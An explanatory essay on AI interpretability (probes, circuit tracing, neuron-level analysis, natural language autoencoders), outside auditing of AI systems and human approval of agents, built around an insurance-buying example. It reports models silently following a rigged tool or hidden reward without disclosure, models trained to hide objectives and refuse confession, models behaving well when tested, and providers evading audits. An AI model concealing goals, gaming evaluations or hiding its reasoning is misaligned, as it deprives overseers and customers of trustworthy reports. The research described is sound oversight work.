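Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and the sigmoid converts w·h + b into a probability p. In a toy model with three activations, let w = (1, 0, −1) and b = −2. A policy that produces h = (2, 1, −1) gives w·h + b = 1 and p = 0.73. Another that produces h = (0, 1, 1) gives w·h + b = −3 and p = 0.05.

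To build a probe for flood exclusions, a researcher would run the model on labelled policy documents, save the activations from a middle layer, and adjust w and b until p was high for documents with the exclusion and low for the rest. The model wouldn't change. The researcher would then test the probe on documents that weren't used to train it.

Probing, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* calls "the dumbest possible technique", takes little enough extra computation to run on live traffic, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their best system uses the probe's result when its score is extreme and sends the uncertain cases, less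 than a tenth of the total, to a language model. It missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which would be a serious problem for insurance documents. For example, a probe might average its score over a 20,000-token policy in which the exclusion takes up 20 tokens. If those 20 score +5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.994, almost the same as the −1 for a policy with no exclusion. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts with designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

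Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, uses probes to find names, addresses and other personal details in messages to its AI agents. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), an account by the vendor, Goodfire, reports that the probe scored 96 percent on a combined measure of missed details and false alarms. The model whose activations it used scored only 51 percent when prompted to do the same job. That model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs beside the one that answers the user. A probe on this second model can find an address in a message, and could likewise find a flood exclusion in a policy, but it would reveal nothing about how the model that answers the user made its choice.

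Every new model needs a new probe, so an operator that switches models overnight loses the old one. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much work a replacement takes. They trained probes on 20 open models with between 32 and a million labelled examples. Their error measure is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example below a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For probes that judge whether a statement is true, in one family of models, the lowest error they could reach was roughly

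E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling the size cuts the error by about 14 percent. Larger models also need fewer labels. A probe on the smallest model needed 8,200 examples to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, while one on the largest needed 240. An operator could plausibly label 240 policy clauses in a few days.

Wu and Wei also had to keep probes from relying on superficial cues. In many public datasets the label is obvious from the words alone, so a flood probe might just respond to the word "flood". To prevent this, they built minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in the part that decides the label. For insurance, one document could read "we cover damage caused by rising groundwater" and the other "we exclude damage caused by rising groundwater".

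Even a very accurate probe shows only that researchers can recover the information from the activations. The model may not have used that information when it chose.

### Tracing what contributed to an output

To trace a decision, the researcher starts from a word in the reply, such as the number of the chosen policy, and works backwards. The researcher breaks the model's activations into parts that might each stand for something. These parts can be neurons, or features found by a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. The researcher then estimates how much each part contributed to the chosen word by multiplying the part's activation by the effect a small increase in it would have on the output.

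Suppose s is the model's score for the £362 policy minus its score for a £371 policy with flood cover, and only two features matter.

| Feature | Activation | Effect on s per unit | Contribution to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 3.0 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Flood exclusion | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The total is 1.4, so the model picks the cheaper policy with probability sigmoid(1.4), or 80 percent. In this toy case, the model detected the exclusion, which counted against the cheaper policy but not enough to outweigh the factors in its favor.

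These contributions are estimates, so the researcher tests them by changing the features and running the model again. Switching off the exclusion feature should raise the probability to 92 percent, and tripling it should lower it to 35 percent. If neither change has the expected effect, the estimate was wrong. That can easily happen in a real model, because the effect of a small change doesn't always predict the effect of a large one, and because the dictionary may have no entry for the concept that mattered.

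Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced outputs directly to neurons. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. They also studied questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state, and found small groups of neurons that represented the step from city to state. Changing these neurons changed the answer.

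The closest published case to the misjudged exclusion comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a sum whose correct answer was 491. The user asked the model to work it out with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Tracing showed that it had computed 491 before it called the tool. Features for both numbers contributed to the final answer, but the model drew more heavily on the earlier one. So the model had represented the tool's result but given it too little weight to change the answer, which matches the explanation in (b) for the flood exclusion.

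### Are single neurons understandable?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If neurons can be interpreted after all, researchers could do without sparse autoencoders and avoid the errors they introduce.

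In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and modern models, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

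A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model relies mainly on its strong activations. In another Qwen model, removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the parts tested made its text predictions only 2.9 percent worse. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate it, though the comparison was with random text, which made the task easy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix concepts.

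In late November, Anthropic published related results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what neurons add to the output, not only what activates them. Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model seems to respond to unrelated things, because it activates on texts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John".

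The 90 percent and the 1 percent therefore measure different things, and neither confirms the other. Cammarata's figure describes the jobs a neuron has across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap's describes single occasions. Cammarata's figure also depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

How much researchers would have to read is also in dispute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number rose about twentyfold, because larger models have many more neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the companies knows whether the results apply to models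 with unpublished designs.

The evidence that neurons are more readable than researchers believed in 2023 looks strong, but that doesn't mean decisions are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons have some connection to the fact. An investigator might be able to label every neuron involved in the insurance choice and still have thousands of labels to combine. Neurons had mixed results as tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour.

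### Translating activations into sentences

Probes require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't, because it translates a list of activations into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that training one takes three copies of the model under study:

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, processes ordinary text. Researchers save its activations h for particular tokens at one layer.
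2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs about it.
3. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original h.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it closer.

Since nobody knows what h "really" means, there is no answer key for the paragraphs. The assumption is that text from which one can rebuild the activations must contain much of their information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

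1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

Reconstructors are scored on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The researchers' reconstructor started at 0.3 to 0.4, after practice on text summaries, and reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is still missing from the text.

The two copies could have developed a private code, since the score doesn't require the paragraphs to mean what they appear to mean. To test for this, the researchers reworded the paragraphs, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the paragraphs' ordinary meaning.

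Editing experiments provided evidence that the NLA's text can describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete, with a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, the NLA's text indicated a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text's references from rabbits to mice, put both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

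Another experiment is more like the partner instruction. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and altered the activations at a single token of the system prompt to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence than the couplet experiment, because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced.

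NLAs also produce false statements. The text for the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than those about specific details, and that statements which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but there is no such check for a false statement about the model's reasoning. An NLA might produce "the policy lacks flood cover but price matters more" because it is plausible text for an insurance prompt. Anthropic therefore tries to confirm NLA findings by other methods. For the rigged tool, NLA text first suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance, and tracing confirmed it.

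In an auditing test, investigators had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA helped a lot, but most investigations still failed. NLAs also take a lot of computation, because they write hundreds of tokens for every token they examine. At 300 tokens each, examining one layer across the whole 30,000-token insurance prompt would mean writing nine million tokens.

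Developers could spoil the method by training against it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the research, warns that rewarding a model for innocent-looking translations would encourage it to satisfy the reader. Penalising written reasoning is risky for the same reason.

### An experiment for the misjudged exclusion

A partial explanation can be enough to answer a specific question. A doctor can confirm a broken wrist with an X-ray without understanding the rest of the body, and an investigator can test cause (b) without explaining the other 25 billion numbers. To confirm cause (b), the investigator must show that the model represented the exclusion when it chose and that the exclusion had too little effect on the choice.

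For the first part, the investigator trains a probe on minimal pairs of policy documents and checks it on clauses with new wording. The investigator then feeds the stored prompt and reply back through the same version of the model. This reproduces the original activations, apart from small rounding differences, because the model doesn't have to generate the reply again. The investigator applies the probe to the activations just before the model names the policy. A score near 0 would suggest that the model no longer represented the exclusion at that point, perhaps because it had failed to retain it across six long documents.

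If the score is high, the investigator moves on to the second part, which requires changing things and letting the model choose again. These results are invented.

| Version, run 100 times | Purchases of the £362 policy |
|---|---|
| Stored prompt, unchanged | 90 |
| Exclusion replaced with a clause that covers floods | 96 |
| Exclusion direction strengthened in the activations | 25 |
| Random direction added at the same strength | 88 |

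Combined with a high probe score, these numbers would support (b). The exclusion reduced purchases by only six in a hundred, although the customer had asked for flood cover. Strengthening the exclusion's direction stopped most purchases and a random change didn't, so the direction probably influences the choice. If strengthening it had made no difference, the probe might have found a pattern that the model doesn't use.

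As a further control, the investigator could rewrite the request to say that flood cover doesn't matter, then strengthen the direction again. If the model still rejected the £362 policy, the direction would probably represent something cruder, such as "bad policy".

The experiment can't prove that (b) caused this particular purchase. The probe score comes from the actual decision, but the counts describe the model's general tendency. Artificial changes can also push a model into states that no real prompt would produce. If the prompt also contained the partner instruction, the investigator would have to repeat the runs without it.

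The experiment helps the operator choose a fix within the model step. If the model stopped representing the exclusion, shorter prompts might help. If the model represented it but gave it too little weight, the operator needs a firmer instruction or a different model.

### Who can run these tools

All three methods require the activations, and an operator that rents a closed model normally receives only text. The operator can experiment with the prompt, but it can't train a probe on the model or strengthen a direction inside it. The model developer could do both. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but those audits examined the models in general, not one customer's use of them for insurance. Whether an outside auditor can get this access is a separate problem.

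An operator that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has everything it needs except the expertise. Anthropic has released its NLA training code and trained NLAs for several open models, and people can try them in a browser on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. The operator must keep the exact version of the model that made each purchase, or a later investigator will examine a different one. It could also run a flood probe during every renewal and record the score in the trace, which would take little computation. The program could then hold any purchase where the probe indicated an exclusion that the customer had ruled out.

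An operator with a closed model might run the stored prompt on an open one. This could suggest hypotheses about the closed model's decision, but it would explain only the open model's choice.

### The case for a model that needs no explaining

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on such investigations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin points out that an explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that matches the original in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of them.

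Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Where the data consist of meaningful fields, simple models often do about as well. For example, three rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret scoring program in the Loomis case. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

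The objection about imitation applies only partly to the methods in this field. Probes and tracing use the model's own activations, and researchers can test their findings by changing those activations. The objection applies more directly to NLAs because the text they produce is an approximation and may be wrong about the point in question.

The main reply to Rudin is that interpretable models often don't perform as well as opaque ones on prose, such as the insurers' policy documents. Defenders of opaque models can also use Chesterman's comparison with medicine, but it doesn't help where the law requires reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives mortgage assessments as a case where these models can't legally be used because they are opaque.

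For the insurance renewal, the operator can follow most of Rudin's advice by splitting the work between a language model and a coded rule. The model reads each policy and fills in the `flood_cover` field, and the rule rejects every policy without flood cover and buys the cheapest of the rest. The model can still misread a clause, but a person can check for that error in the document, and the decision no longer involves a hidden weighting of price against flood risk. This works because the customer's requirements were definite. If a customer asked for "the policy that suits me best", the model would have to choose the weighting, unless the operator first turned the request into rules and asked the customer to agree to them.

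## What can an outside auditor establish?

An operator that investigates its own assistant may have a stake in the findings, and the insurance customer can't see enough to investigate. A regulator or consumer group might therefore ask an outside auditor to do it. The auditor has to decide what to examine, and then depends on the companies for access.

### Model, product and organisation

Ojewale and colleagues cite a scheme by Mökander and co-authors that separates audits of the model, the application built on it, and the organisation's governance. Auditors can reach different verdicts on the same purchase depending on which of these they examine.

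Suppose an auditor gives the insurance model 300 complete policy documents and asks whether each one covers floods. The model answers correctly every time, and the auditor reports that it reads policies reliably. In the product, however, the operator's code removes the flood exclusion before the model receives the document. The assistant therefore keeps buying policies without flood cover, even though the auditor's report on the model is accurate.

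An auditor of the product would run whole renewals for invented customers and compare each policy with the request, which would catch this fault. A product with a mediocre model might also pass if a coded check stopped every purchase that lacked flood cover. An auditor of the organisation would examine who approved the shortening code, whether anyone tested it after the last change, and what staff did with complaints. The auditor could discover that the operator had known about the fault for months.

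### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and activations and train the model further. Outside-the-box access provides information about the system's development and deployment. The table splits outside-the-box access in two because the operator holds one part and the model developer holds most of the other.

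| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could reveal about the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run test renewals | The assistant sometimes drops flood cover |
| Traces, code and system prompts | Follow a purchase through the pipeline | The code cut the exclusion, or the prompt favoured a partner |
| Model internals | Probe, alter or retrain the model | The model registered the exclusion but gave it little weight |
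| Training data, internal documents and staff | Trace a flaw to its origin | Why the model undervalues exclusions, and who knew |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. The partner instruction, for example, takes effect only when the partner's price is under the customer's limit. An auditor whose invented customers all set a limit of £300 might never see it take effect. Auditors limited to queries also can't study components separately, so they can't tell whether the code or the model lost the flood cover. A company that knows the test questions can also correct its answers to them without fixing the flaw.

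With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to an input would make the model fail. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities it has but doesn't normally show.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least query access, though this is not always enough. Query access works for any type of model, carries less risk of leaks than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves. The last point is strong in the case of home insurance, because an auditor who buys a hundred policies through the assistant and reads them will find a common fault whatever its cause. Casper and colleagues seem right about rare faults and about causes. They also seem right to ask that every audit report state what access the auditor had, since "no problems found" means much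 less from someone who could only use the app.

### Looking for a planted objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that developers use in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

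The result fits the argument for deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. The training data also included documents describing the flaws, so a team could learn a lot about them by searching the text. A developer's real training data might not contain such documents.

In a successor study, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in AI models, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, so even a successful run could leave nine other suspicions to rule out.

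| Investigator's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the model's attempts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |

None of these requires the model's activations. On the easiest type of model, tools that use activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, still below the best of the other tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. The investigator found the secrets of the hardest group in only about 22 percent of runs, whatever tools it used.

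One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and no tool for reading activations helped. When the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

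These results suggest that an auditor with deep access and little idea of what to look for may do worse than one with good questions. They don't refute Casper and colleagues, though. The investigator was a fairly small model that often misused its tools, and it had neither the training data nor any staff to question. The best tools also need more access than the public interface of most products allows, since a customer can't type the first words of the insurance assistant's reply.

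### What 300 clean tests prove

Auditors often report that a system passed every test. Suppose each renewal has the same probability p of losing the flood cover, independently of the others. The chance that n test renewals all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is the p for which that chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

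If all 300 tests pass, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1 percent. If the assistant handles a million renewals, up to 10,000 customers could still end up without the flood cover they asked for, though the true number may be far lower, even zero. The 95 percent means that if the failure rate were 1 percent or more, all 300 tests would pass at most about one time in twenty.

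Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. If a person needs ten minutes to read each policy, reading all 30,000 would take 5,000 hours.

The tests must also be independent and resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for an agent. If an auditor builds 300 tests from 30 policy documents, and success depends only on the document, the auditor has only 30 independent tests and the bound is about 10 percent. Testing an agent's steps separately doesn't solve the problem, because a run of 20 steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failure, goes wrong about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

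Reading the system prompt gives an auditor a greater advantage when the condition being tested is rare. Suppose the partner's offer falls under the customer's limit in 5 percent of renewals. A random set of 300 tests then includes about 15 such cases, and if all 15 pass, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above roughly 18 percent in those cases. An auditor who has read the system prompt can design all 300 tests so that the offer falls under the limit.

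The bound also applies only to the version tested. Strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero when the operator switches models or edits the system prompt. Even a routine update can matter, as it did for one of the models in the mock shop.

Running more tests doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever a customer looks invented, 30,000 clean results show only how it treats invented customers. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier experimental models that could detect when they were being evaluated. Round prices or addresses that don't exist can reveal that a customer is invented. An auditor can make the tests more realistic by basing them on recorded renewals, but this requires access to the operator's traces.

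### Is the tested model the one that serves customers?

A provider can advertise one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one, perhaps to save money or because the advertised model is busy. The auditor's results then describe a model that some customers never use.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect this from outside. Earlier work had trained classifiers to recognise a model's writing style. These could tell different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy, and larger and smaller members of one family with about 80 percent. When Cai and colleagues tried such classifiers on quantised copies, whose parameters are stored with less precision to save memory, accuracy fell to around 50 percent, the same as guessing. Asking a model its name didn't help much, because a system prompt could make it give a different one, and most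 models could identify only their family and developer.

Providers can also evade tests. They can send well-known test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one, much as a model might behave well only when it is being evaluated. Or they can use the cheaper model for only a small share of requests, so that most of the auditor's sample comes from the advertised model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this partial substitution. Honest providers also differ in how they serve a model, for example in how much randomness they allow, and a crude test can mistake those differences for cheating. Once earlier tests had to tolerate the same honest settings, they had no power to detect 10 percent substitution from 200 requests. The new method scores each reply by how surprising it would be if the claimed model had written it:

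score = (surprisal of the reply − typical surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to a text. A reply's score is the number of standard deviations its surprisal is above the average. If the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, a reply at 210 scores 1, which is unremarkable, and one at 240 scores 4. The auditor looks for a few extreme scores rather than a change in the average score, because legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that stay unusual under any setting.

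To compute these scores, an auditor needs the claimed model's probabilities. The auditor can get them by running the model if its weights are open, but would need the developer's help if the model is closed. Cai and colleagues found that comparing probabilities gave stronger evidence than comparing text, but not all providers returned probabilities. In March 2025, some returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, and others, including Anthropic, returned none. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses the more usual case, where an outsider sees only a fixed user interface, by looking for signs of substitution in the reasoning summaries.

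Stronger checks need the provider's cooperation. One option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can certify which software it is running. Cai and colleagues consider it promising, though it depends on suitable hardware and on providers choosing to use it. Another option is a cryptographic proof, which can work without special hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the provider first commits to a model, then proves that this model produced each response. An auditor could test the committed model, and a customer's software could later check that the same model produced the responses it receives.

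Anthropic and its collaborators built a prototype, FlashProve, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per processor as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Because proofs require so much computing, a provider might prove a random sample of replies or those behind large payments, but probably not every chat. A proof of the model's identity also does not verify the rest of the pipeline, so the right model may have answered a prompt from which the operator's code had removed the flood exclusion.

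### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor examine them for bias each year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a poor result doesn't by itself stop an employer from using the tool.

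For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

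The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A narrow audit duty like this law's can miss most of what matters. A similar rule for insurance assistants might require a yearly table of average savings. An operator could then publish excellent figures without anyone checking whether the policies cover floods.

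### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The most extensive recent audit of an AI company looked at its organisation, not a consumer product. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and METR's access grew considerably during 2026.

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September (METR, 2026), relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR could also test the model itself for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

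In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about overall risk.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the November assessment and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic also gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

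METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. One public piece of evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

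METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

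Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. An outsider can't check that reading. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all. The arrangement did leave METR free to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

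The UK Parliament's business committee then asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. The committee asked for a copy by 11 December.

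Byrne's distinction seems right. Rivals can't exploit what a parliamentary committee keeps confidential, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. For now, METR has seen the evidence but can't impose consequences, and the elected body demanding answers hasn't seen it.

### Access without publication

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Competitors could copy training methods, and anyone who stole a model's parameters could run it without safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors. Operators' traces also contain customers' addresses and claims.

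Most of these are reasons against publication or copying, and an auditor may need neither. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying its parameters. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, or accept legal duties of confidentiality, as auditors do in other industries. Anthropic's answer is to give METR staff access similar to an employee's and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they evaluate.

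Under all of these arrangements, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement if the auditor is competent and can publish conclusions the company dislikes, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. An auditor that wants access again therefore has some reason to soften its criticism, even if it is unpaid.

The insurance operator has a much weaker case for secrecy than a developer guarding its training methods. An auditor could read the system prompt at the operator's office, run several hundred renewals for invented customers, and publish only whether the prompt favours a partner and how often the renewal dropped the flood cover. The audit would not disclose any customer's address, and competitors would learn little more than they could by using the app.

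## Does approval by a person keep the user in control?

An audit usually comes too late to help the customer who has just lost flood cover. A more familiar safeguard is to require the software to ask for approval before it acts. If the insurance assistant had waited for approval before paying, the customer could have refused. Whether they would have refused depends on what the screen showed and how many such requests they had already approved that week.

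### Four ways to supervise an agent

A user can approve each action, approve a plan before the work starts, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the result afterwards. Approving a plan might not have saved the flood cover, because "compare six insurers, then buy the cheapest policy that keeps flood cover" is a sound plan. Watching would have left too little time to react, because in the invented trace the payment went out two seconds after the model's reply arrived at 09:00:17. A review that evening would have worked if the customer had read the new policy and could still cancel it. Approving each action gives the user the most chances to stop a mistake, but it takes the most time.

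*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that a product can give its user. One of them is "operator", which here means a user, not the company that offers the product.

| User's role | What the user can do | In the insurance renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plan and direct the work, calling on the agent for help | The customer compares quotes and asks for a summary of one |
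| Collaborator | Share the work, edit the plan, take over at any time | The agent collects quotes and the customer picks one |
| Consultant | Give preferences and feedback, but not take over | The agent asks how much flood cover matters |
| Approver | Supply passwords and sign off important actions | The agent asks "Pay £362?" |
| Observer | Read the log and use an emergency off-switch | The agent reports "renewed, saved £48" |

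Feng and colleagues treat the user's role as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. The same model could therefore power all five versions of the insurance assistant. They leave open how a designer can keep people in the approver role from approving without looking.

### What people do with the controls

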